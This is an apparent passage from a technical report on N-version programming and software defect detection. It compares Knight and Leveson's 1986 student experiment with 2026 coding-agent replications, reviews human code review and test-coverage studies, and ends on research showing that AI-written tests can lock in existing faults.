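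A second model helps most when the problem comes from using one model to write, test and review the code. A model's faults tend to come from gaps in its own knowledge, so it may catch fewer faults in its own code than its reviews of other people's code would suggest. A different model does not have all the same gaps. Another of Zietsman's functions swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped values as correct in all five reviews, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. Buyers need to check which model a product uses, though, because different products can run on related models. Amazon's coding assistant, which also took part, ran on a version of Claude.

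Changing the model does not help if the checker still sees the author's reasoning. A persuasive explanation of a wrong rule can mislead any reader, and in Salako and Strigini's terms it is a shared event that adds a covariance. The remedy is to give the checker the specification and the code without the explanation, though this also withholds anything useful in it. Even a checker with a fresh context is not completely isolated, because an AI author's comments in the code pass on its interpretation. In one of Zietsman's experiments, the comments originally stated the correct rules and the reviewer found bugs by comparing the code with them, so Zietsman had to replace them with neutral ones. If the comments state a wrong rule, the same comparison could make faulty code look correct.

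## Experiments with several versions of one program

The difficulty model predicts that separately written versions will usually fail together more often than chance, but not how large the effect is in real programs. Two researchers measured this in the 1980s with student programmers, and in 2026 several groups repeated the measurement with AI models.

### Twenty-seven student programs

By the early 1980s, engineers had installed pairs of separately written programs in an airliner and in railway signalling. Someone had even suggested that voting among versions would make elaborate development methods unnecessary, so companies could order the versions by mail from hobbyists. But no experiment had properly tested the assumption that versions fail independently. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had accepted any output on which both versions agreed, so they could not have noticed a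 shared mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) set out to test the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined them into 241 yes-or-no outputs, the last of which was the launch decision. The students had instructions not to discuss the project with each other, and received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed a shared fault from all of them.

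Passing 200 tests rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. Knight and Leveson therefore ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had passed several million tests in an earlier project. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so they estimated that a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of service.

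Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

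Similar teaching at one university did not explain the shared faults, since a preliminary analysis found every one of them in programs from both Virginia and Irvine. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students.

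The paper angered some supporters of N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some critics of misstating their work. Their original conclusion was fairly narrow. They had tested one small problem, and they claimed only that voting may improve reliability less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless. They advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until more evidence was available.

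### How different mistakes coincide

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which makes the results differ in borderline cases. The mistake made each of the four programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but made them fail together on only eight.

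Another shared mistake had the opposite effect. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were among the 231. How much the failures overlap therefore depends on the surrounding code as well as on the mistake.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced every failure to its fault. Some faults came from logically equivalent errors by different programmers. Others looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. For instance, three radar echoes that lie almost in a straight line could make an angle calculation fail in one program and a circle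 calculation fail in another. Brilliant and her colleagues therefore doubted that small differences in how the teams worked would greatly reduce correlated failures.

Ordinary testing may raise the proportion of shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips and leave the misconceptions that programmers share. That can't be the whole explanation, because some slips survived too. One student typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`. The program failed on 1,297 of the million inputs, so it had about a 77% chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests.

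Development practice seems to have some effect on how often versions fail together. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that developing several versions is a better investment than spending the same money on making one version as good as possible, even though the versions' failures are correlated. He thought this was especially true where failures are expensive, and he expected the advantage of several versions to grow as the versions improve.

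Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against Knight and Leveson's data. They formed every possible group of three student programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a group of three on about 37, a 19-fold reduction. Based on the published failure counts, voting would have reduced failures about 640-fold if the programs had failed independently. It is therefore reasonable both to consider the improvement worth having, as Hatton did, and to warn against relying on the much larger improvement that independence would give, as Knight and Leveson did.

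To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues then removed the worst programs one at a time. The benefit of voting first fell from 19-fold to sevenfold and later rose as high as 92-fold, though by then very few failures were left to count. A second data set showed the opposite trend. It came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) ran 20 versions of another program on roughly 900,000 inputs under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of between 2 and 64, and it tended to help less when the versions were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell beforehand which trend a project will follow, so nobody can promise that three versions will be better value than one.

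Twenty or thirty programs make a small sample. van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to a single specification. The programs came from an online contest site. Its archive holds over 2.5 million programs for more than 1,500 problems, according to van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008). Almeida and colleagues recently repeated this kind of analysis on programs from the same site, keeping only one working program per author and language. For one problem this left 15,295 programs, and their failures still overlapped more than independent failures would.

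### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, members of a system-safety mailing list began discussing a project in which AI had produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalled that people who learn in similar ways make similar mistakes, and suspected that several AI models might share weaknesses too. Later that month, Ron and colleagues published an experiment testing whether they do.

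Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, received Knight and Leveson's specification word for word. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations with one program each. The 15 samples, the 200 acceptance tests, the million random inputs and the definition of failure all followed the original experiment. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Among the 21 rejected, 12 configurations had not delivered the required program, five programs crashed at once, and only four gave a wrong answer.

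The table compares the two experiments. All failure counts are per million inputs.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
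| Average failures of three versions voting | 37 | 131 |

Individually, the agents' programs were better than the students'. More than half never failed, compared with fewer than a quarter of the students'. This comparison may slightly overstate the agents' ability, because the specification has been in print for forty years and the models could have seen it, or discussions of it, in training. Shape of Code also points out that people in later experiments made far fewer errors than the 1986 students.

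The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as independence predicts, while the students' had about ten times as many. But the agents' ratio understates their correlation, because the worst version failed so often that chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Independence predicts about five joint failures among the Rust programs and about three among the Pascal programs, but Ron and colleagues observed 419 in each group.

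### One wrong circle in many programs

The number 419 recurs because one mistake caused nearly all the joint failures. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and is larger than necessary when the triangle has an obtuse angle.

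The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three, their circumcircle, has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that tests the radius of the circumcircle will give the wrong result.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. It affected only 419 of the million inputs, so a program containing it had about a 92% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests.

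Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this explains some faults better than others. Two conditions about angles were ambiguous. The specification let a program use either the angle between two lines or its complement, and after rounding these gave different answers in very close cases. The circle condition was clear enough, but the versions that failed on it used the wrong geometry. A more careful specification would remove the ambiguity about angles. It might not prevent the circle error unless it prescribed the method, and if that method were wrong, every version would repeat the mistake.

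### Voting among the agents' programs

The 48 versions can form 17,296 groups of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet that voting among AI-written versions is a useful engineering strategy.

Hardly any group actually has 131 failures, however. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions share the circle fault. A group of three fails on the 419 affected inputs if at least two of its members have the fault, which is true of

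(153 × 30 + 816) / 17,296 ≈ 31%

of the groups. Here 153 is the number of pairs among the 18 faulty versions, 30 is the number of versions without the fault, and 816 is the number of groups in which all three are faulty. Multiplying 31% by 419 gives 131, the reported average. Someone who picks three versions at random therefore has about a two-in-three chance of a group with no observed failures and nearly a one-in-three chance of one that gets all 419 inputs wrong. Voting among five versions would only lower the second figure to 27%.

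Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst version had 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 versions, or 56%. Without it, the remaining 47 would average about 173 failures each. Groups of three drawn from those 47 would average an estimated 120 to 140, so voting would remove roughly a quarter of the failures instead of two thirds. In the 1986 experiment, the worst program also accounted for about half of all failures, but voting still reduced the average 11-fold when that program was excluded.

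The two experiments differ in how many versions failed on the same input. On 551 of the 1,255 inputs where students' programs failed together, exactly two of the 27 programs failed, and fewer than 1% of all possible groups of three include both. On the 419 circle inputs, 18 of the 48 agents' programs failed. This is why voting left more failures among the agents' programs than among the students', even though the agents' programs were individually more reliable.

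OpenAI's Codex, one of the five agents, produced 11 of the 48 admitted versions, and none of the 11 failed on any of the million inputs. Any one of them, used alone, would have done better than nearly a third of the groups of three. But nobody could have known this without a reliable program to compare them with. The result also comes from one small problem and one program per configuration, so it does not show that Codex is generally free of such faults.

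### Twelve models on 224 problems

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* covers a single problem in depth, while Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems. They started with 1,651 and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, along with a few that had several right answers. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination, producing about 200,000 programs. The study excluded the 41% that failed at least one of three basic tests.

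If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the T remaining tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. With 30 tests and six failures each, that is 1.2 shared failures. The observed overlap averaged two standard deviations above this prediction on ordinary tests. It averaged 3.4 above on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where testers would most like an independent check.

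Voting raised the average share of correct results only slightly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues counted a group as correct on a problem only if most of its programs passed every test. The figures imply that independent programs would have reached about 0.95, so the rise to 0.91 is the 44% of the possible gain mentioned in the previous section. Groups from a single model achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three versions and 24% with five.

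The best combination of two models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions. A combination of two weak models did worse with five versions than single programs did. No combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 when it voted with its strongest partner, GPT-4.1-mini. This repeats Hatton's comparison of several versions with one good version. Here the one good version was more reliable, but choosing it required measuring the models first.

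Counting failure patterns can also make programs look more diverse than they are. One problem was to work out which cells of a grid were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's size, instead of its layout. On another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

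Most of the models were small or old, and all are well behind the best ones of late 2026. They include Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several that run on a single workstation. The stronger models had failure patterns less like those of the others, so combining current models might work better. But in the 2025 multiple-choice study described in the previous section, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this size on the newest models, so it is unclear which tendency prevails in code. Contest problems also have precise specifications, while ordinary projects give models many more chances to misunderstand the same sentence.

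### A human version and an AI version together

Programs written by people and programs written by models may fail on different inputs. Almeida and colleagues tested this on three contest problems, using old programs by people and new ones by 14 models. They studied pairs that fail only if both programs fail on the same input. Such a pair suits a system in which either program can trigger a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor.

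In one of the problems, the program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule generates from any number between them. Among programs that fail on average once in 10,000 inputs, pairing two human-written programs reduced failures 168-fold, and pairing two AI-written programs reduced them about 3,300-fold. Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one reduced them about 6,300-fold, not far from the 10,000-fold reduction expected if the two failed independently. In some comparisons, mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent, which requires the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

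The test suite shows where much of this difference comes from. It contains every combination of i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, or 5,000 inputs. On 3,725 of them the human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from the commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. The number of combinations in which i is larger than j is

99 + 98 + … + 50 = 3,725

so many people had probably assumed that the smaller number always comes first. The commercial models seldom fell into this trap. Programs from the smaller open-weight models often failed on the same number of inputs, so being written by an AI does not by itself make a program a good partner for a human one. The problem is also decades old and people have discussed it widely online, so the better models may have learned about the trap from those discussions. They would not have that advantage with a company's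 own unpublished requirements.

The other two problems gave less impressive results. If programs that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs had failed independently, pairing them would have reduced failures 100,000-fold. At that failure rate, on a problem about whether one number divides the factorial of another, mixed pairs reduced failures 407-fold, human pairs 212-fold and AI pairs 119-fold. On a problem about the prime factors of factorials, human pairs did better than AI pairs. Almeida and colleagues warn against relying on the most extreme ratios, one of which exceeds 2.9 million, because they can arise when a single kind of fault dominates a small pool or when the human program supplies nearly all the reliability.

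Writing the versions in different programming languages has had mixed effects. Ron and colleagues' data included 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit, with the gain rising from 37% to 44% of what was possible. Almeida and colleagues found much larger benefits for some combinations, such as C++ with Java. Changing the language can only help with faults that depend on the language. Python's whole numbers have no upper limit, so a Python version of the midpoint function would not overflow, but a programmer who picks the wrong circle would make the same mistake in any language.

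### Voting on outputs and comparing them

Voting masks errors, because the system outputs the majority's answer and the user may never learn that one version disagreed. Comparing outputs without a vote only flags errors, so a person or another mechanism has to respond. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps. Such designs work only if stopping is safe, which it usually isn't for an aircraft's main flight controls.

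Comparing versions is much better than voting at catching a mistake that many but not all of them share. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a vote among three randomly chosen versions returns a wrong answer on the circle inputs 31% of the time. Comparing the same three misses the fault only if all of them have it, which happens in 816 of 17,296 groups, or about 5%. But comparing causes more interruptions: a group that includes the worst version would stop about 10,000 times in a million inputs, whereas a vote would usually let the other two versions carry on.

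Before release, an interruption does little harm, because a developer can investigate the disagreement and fix the program. For AI-written code, comparing versions at this stage may be the better use of them. A developer could generate three versions, run them on the same random inputs, investigate every difference and release only one. About 7,000 random inputs give a 95% chance of triggering the circle fault at least once. Someone still has to check the specification to decide which version is right, because the majority can be wrong.

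Valentin and colleagues use disagreement in this way as a substitute for a test oracle. With ten programs per task, their method caught about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Using 50 programs raised that share by eight percentage points, at five times the cost. The method also ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as tests with known answers did, so it works well for choosing between models even though it misses many individual errors.

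Two programs can disagree without either having a fault in the ordinary sense, for example when they add the same numbers in a different order and their results differ in the last decimal place. Knight and Leveson had read about such false alarms in an earlier experiment, so they gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers. The agents had that function too, but the trouble with the two angle conditions still arose. When a specification allows several right answers, as when it asks for any shortest route, the comparison has to accept all of them. Nogueira and colleagues avoided the need for this by removing such problems.

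The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the inputs may not reach the fault or the comparison may cover too few of the outputs. Comparing only the launch decision, for example, would miss many of the errors in the other 240 outputs. More versions help if at least some of them are right. With five of the agents' programs instead of three, the chance that all of them have the circle fault falls from about 5% to 0.5%. But more versions don't help if they all make the same mistake. On Almeida and colleagues' problem about the prime factors of factorials, most programs from the commercial models failed on some or all inputs, perhaps because they did not lay out the results exactly as the specification required. If the models all chose the same wrong layout, comparing their programs would have raised no alarm, but adding one of the many correct human-written programs would have revealed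 a disagreement.

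## Experiments on how well people find defects

Most projects have only one version of each program, so people look for its faults by reading the code and running tests. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how well this works by giving programmers a program with known faults and counting how many they find. The programmers find fewer than many of their peers would expect, and these results give a standard for judging AI testers and reviewers.

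### Reading the code and running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 74 people look for 34 faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. Forty-two were advanced students at the University of Maryland. The other 32 were professionals at NASA and one of its contractors, with ten years' experience on average. The programs formatted text, plotted points, handled short lists and maintained a database of references.

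Each participant checked three programs, using a different method on each. Code readers worked out what each part of the code did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers could run the program but not see its code, so they chose typical and borderline inputs from the specification. Structural testers had the code and wrote tests until they had executed every statement, or nearly every one. They received the specification only afterwards, to judge whether the outputs were right.

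People who read the code found 54% of the faults on average, functional testers 55% and structural testers 41%. The professionals found 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They found 3.3 faults an hour by reading and 1.8 by either kind of testing. In one student group, readers and functional testers did equally well and structural testers did worse. No method was clearly better in the other student group, which had only 13 members.

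Other experiments disagree about how well reading code finds faults. Basili and Selby cite a 1978 experiment by Hetzel in which readers found fewer faults than functional testers. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals check a small program by one of seven methods. He found that group reviews of the code did about as well as methods that ran it. Hetzel and Myers used other ways of reading, which may explain some of the disagreement.

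The number of faults people found varied widely in both Myers's experiment and Basili and Selby's. In the latter, some participants found every fault in a program and others found none. Experience explained little of this variation. The professionals found 50% of the faults and the two student groups found 55% and 40%, although the groups did not all check the same programs.

### Which faults each method finds

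Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found less than a third of these and structural testers about a quarter. Functional testers found two thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, while the others found fewer than half. Structural testers had particular trouble with code that the programmer had forgotten to write, and 44% of them found no fault of this kind. Tests designed to execute the existing code are unlikely to reveal that something is missing from it.

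The evidence for the readers' advantage on interface faults is narrow. Six of the 13 interface faults were in the list program, which a student had written for a class. All six seem to come from the same confusion about whether a variable held the list's length or the length plus one. A reader who noticed it could find several faults at once.

### Failures that testers see and do not report

A test reveals a fault only if it triggers a failure and somebody notices. When people act as the test oracle, judging whether the output is correct, they miss a large share of the wrong results. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the testers' inputs triggered 68% of the faults, but the testers reported only 70% of those, or about 48% of all the faults. One fault was a spelling mistake in an error message, "word to long". Nearly three quarters of the testers who had that program made it print the message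 but did not report the mistake, though some may have thought it too trivial to mention.

People also misjudge how many faults they have missed. The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely, but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. Even so, the professionals preferred functional testing because they believed it was the most effective.

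### Fagan's inspections

Companies often have a group, rather than one person, review the code. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal version that Fagan introduced at IBM. About four people, usually including the designer, the programmer and a tester, study the material separately and then meet for up to two hours under a trained moderator. They go through every piece of logic with checklists of common errors and leave the repairs for later.

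Fagan's highest figure, 82% of known errors found by inspection, comes from a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand lines, and testing of the individual parts found another eight. Acceptance tests and six months of use found none, though a fault that caused no failure in that time would not appear in the total. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

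These percentages are for a whole team, which can reach them without any member being unusually good at finding errors. Four people who each find 35% of the errors will together find 82% if their misses are independent.

Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are less formal group reviews. Part of an IBM operating system that had been inspected showed 38% fewer errors in later testing than a sample that had gone through walk-throughs. Inspections also raised coding productivity by 23%, even after counting the time they took. People may work better simply because someone is studying them, so Fagan also examined a random sample of work done after inspections had become routine. But that check does not rule out differences in the programmers' skill or the difficulty of the code. At Aetna, the comparison was with a prediction from the company's estimating program. The project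 took 46.5 programmer days instead of the predicted 62. Fagan warned that the results might not hold elsewhere.

### How much a second person adds

Fagan thought that people found far more errors in the meeting than while preparing for it, but Votta later studied 50 industrial design inspections and found that only about 5% of the defects were first discovered in the meeting. This suggests that most of a team's advantage comes from several people looking separately. Myers's results also support this, since the methods that did best, both in errors found and in cost, used pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings.

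Two people using different methods could find more faults than one person because they put in more hours or because the methods find different faults. In the railway signalling experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, mixing methods helped in one program. There, adding a tester to a reader cuts the share of missed faults from 44% to 18%, a drop of 26 percentage points, while adding a second reader would cut it by 19 points. Adding a reader to a tester cuts the share by 31 points, while adding a second tester would cut it by 16. The extra person therefore accounts for between half and three quarters of the gain, and the change of method for the rest.

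Basili and Selby's data suggest an even smaller benefit from mixing methods. If two people's misses on any one fault are independent, the averages for six classes of fault imply that a reader and a functional tester would together miss about 28% of the faults. Two readers would also miss about 28%, and two functional testers about 31%. These estimates are rough because faults within a class also differ in which method finds them. Hetzel found that a mixture of reading, functional testing and structural testing did no better than functional testing alone.

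Nobody in Basili and Selby's experiment checked the same program twice, so the experiment did not measure how much a second check by the same person helps. Such a check would be the closest human counterpart to having a model review its own code again.

### A fully covered function that is wrong

The list program includes a function that should return the first element of a list, or zero if the list is empty. Translated from Fortran into Java, it reads:

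```
int first(int[] items, int length) {
    if (length <= 1) return 0;
    return items[0];
}
```

Suppose a tester tries an empty list and gets 0, then tries the list 7, 3 and gets 7. Both answers are right, and the two tests execute every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. But the function wrongly returns 0 for a list that contains only 7.

Mutation testing would draw attention to this fault. One of its standard changes replaces `<=` with `<`, and both tests still pass. To detect the change, the tester has to try a list of length one, which shows that the altered function is right and the original is wrong. Mutation testing did not help with the midpoint function.

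### Coverage, mutation score and the number of tests

In Basili and Selby's sessions with professionals, the tests executed 97% of the statements on average, and testers with higher coverage did not find more faults. However, nearly everyone was close to the maximum coverage, so there was little variation to study.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random subsets of between three and 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. For each subset, they measured coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with one small inserted fault) that it detected. Across subsets of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both measures put the subsets in the same order.

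Larger subsets cover more code and detect more mutants, so size alone could produce such a correlation. The correlation was weaker among subsets of equal size. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the kind of coverage. For the date library Joda-Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter kinds of coverage, similar to the one that aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target.

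*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes later co-wrote, argues that experimenters should not hold size fixed, because the resulting subsets are unlike anything a programmer would write. Programmers raise coverage by adding tests, and large suites with low coverage hardly exist in practice. The paper also cites a study of 250 Java projects in which coverage was strongly correlated with mutant detection, and taking size into account did not improve the prediction. The disagreement matters more to someone choosing between two suites of equal size, because a difference in coverage may mean little, than to a team deciding whether to test code that no test has reached. New tests of that code can find faults whether coverage or size explains the improvement.

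All these correlations use mutants in place of real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this substitution with 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. The study compared the tests that had missed each fault with the same tests after a developer had added or strengthened one to expose the fault. This improvement raised the mutation score in 75% of comparisons but statement coverage in only 46%, so the mutation score is the more sensitive measure.

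For 73% of the real faults, the test that exposed the fault also detected at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed. Better mutation tools could make this true for about another 10% of the faults. For example, one programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and a tool could imitate that mistake by swapping similar library functions. For the other 17%, Just and colleagues saw no obvious kind of mutant that would have helped.

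Even when a real fault has matching mutants, adding a test that detects the fault may barely raise the mutation score. In the study by Just and colleagues, new tests that did not increase coverage detected two additional mutants on average. The study used 230,000 mutants, or roughly 640 per fault, so two more would raise the score by about a third of a percentage point. A tester therefore learns more from looking at the undetected mutants than from the score.

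The mutation score also depends on the number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 231 real faults by Papadakis and others, in which the correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak or negligible when the test suites were the same size. In Chen and colleagues' own data, suites that detected every detectable mutant found more real faults than suites with full coverage, but they were also much larger. A high mutation score or high coverage is therefore weak evidence that a particular fault is absent, whether a person or a model wrote the tests.

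### Small programs and single sessions

A person can read 365 lines in an afternoon and keep most of them in mind, which is impossible with a program of a million lines, so the experimental results are probably too favourable. But the participants were new to the code, which had no comments, while a company's reviewers may have worked on a program for years. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, or whether people stay as attentive over months of routine reviews as in a session where they know someone has counted the faults.

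Planted faults are another reason to doubt the results. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Basili and Selby used real faults in the list and database programs and a mixture of real and planted faults in the other two. They also counted every fault equally, so a misspelt message counted as much as a lost database record. Using students may have mattered less, since students and professionals got such similar results.

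Experiments on real projects can avoid some of these problems, but researchers have to avoid harming the product. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared inspection methods over a long period while professionals built a commercial program, so the cost and risk to that project had to stay low. Researchers can plant faults much more freely in code that nobody will use.

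One person working for about three hours can therefore be expected to find about half the faults in a small, unfamiliar program. An AI reviewer that finds 60% of the faults in a different program is not necessarily better, because the share people found varied greatly between programs. A fair comparison would give both the same code. It would also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every fault by flagging every line. Basili and Selby did not measure false alarms.

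## Experiments on tests written by AI

AI models can write any number of test inputs, but every test also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct. Like Basili and Selby's testers, models often get the oracle wrong. A model that writes tests from existing code has an extra difficulty, because the code suggests an expected output that may be wrong.

### When the fault becomes the expected result

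Take the function `first` from the previous section, which should return a list's first element but wrongly returns 0 if the list has only one. Suppose a developer gives a model only the code and asks for tests. The line `if (length <= 1) return 0;` looks deliberate, so the model may well write this test for it:

```
assertEquals(0, first(new int[] {7}, 1));
```

The test asserts that the first element of a list containing only 7 is 0. It passes and raises coverage, and later readers may take it as a sign that somebody wanted this behaviour. If a programmer then corrects the function, the test fails and the correction looks like the mistake. A model given only the specification would probably write 7, because nothing in the specification points to 0.

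Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty program affects the tests it then writes. Five models wrote ten programs for each of about 2,300 short Python tasks. For each task, the experimenters kept the faulty program that was hardest to expose and had the models write tests for it. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own answer, and 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

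Adding the code to the description in the prompt lowered fault detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving the models only the code lowered it by only about two more points, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code when they had both. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not make up the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when asked to check its work, but those tests detected fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% with or without the code in the prompt, so the difference in detection probably comes from the tests' expected results. The detection rates are a poor guide to ordinary faults, because the experimenters picked hard ones and used mostly small models.

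Seeing the code can also help. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked two older models to write new ones without any description of the intended behaviour. The new assertions distinguished the buggy version from the repaired one 41% of the time when the models had only the rest of the test, and 54% when they also had the whole faulty class. Much of the gain came from an increase in the share of assertions that compiled, from 49% to 76%. So a model without a description does better when it sees the code, but a usable description is a better source for the expected result.

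### Wrong tests that stay in a project

Programmers keep old tests to catch later changes that break working code. Tools that generate these regression tests normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code is wrong, the tool discards tests that check for the right result and may keep tests that check for the wrong one.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied AI-written tests using the histories of three large Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made 60,780 small changes to the code of 145 past pull requests and kept those that introduced faults the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each fault, using the faulty code and the diff from the previous version.

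Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the test above that expects 0. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault, and an ordinary tool would have discarded those. The rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so that a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test checked that the call raised it.

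The researchers followed 2,480 of the wrong tests through up to 49 later pull requests, and only seven ever began to detect the fault they had enforced. At the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out of the study because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually exposed 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

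The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the exact rates may not carry over to real projects. The model also had no description of what each pull request was for. Older test generators without AI also record current behaviour, but AI produces more tests, and they look as if a person had thought about them. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend checking the expected values against the description of the change, and treating a failing generated test as a possible fault in the code.

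### Faults that tests trigger without detecting

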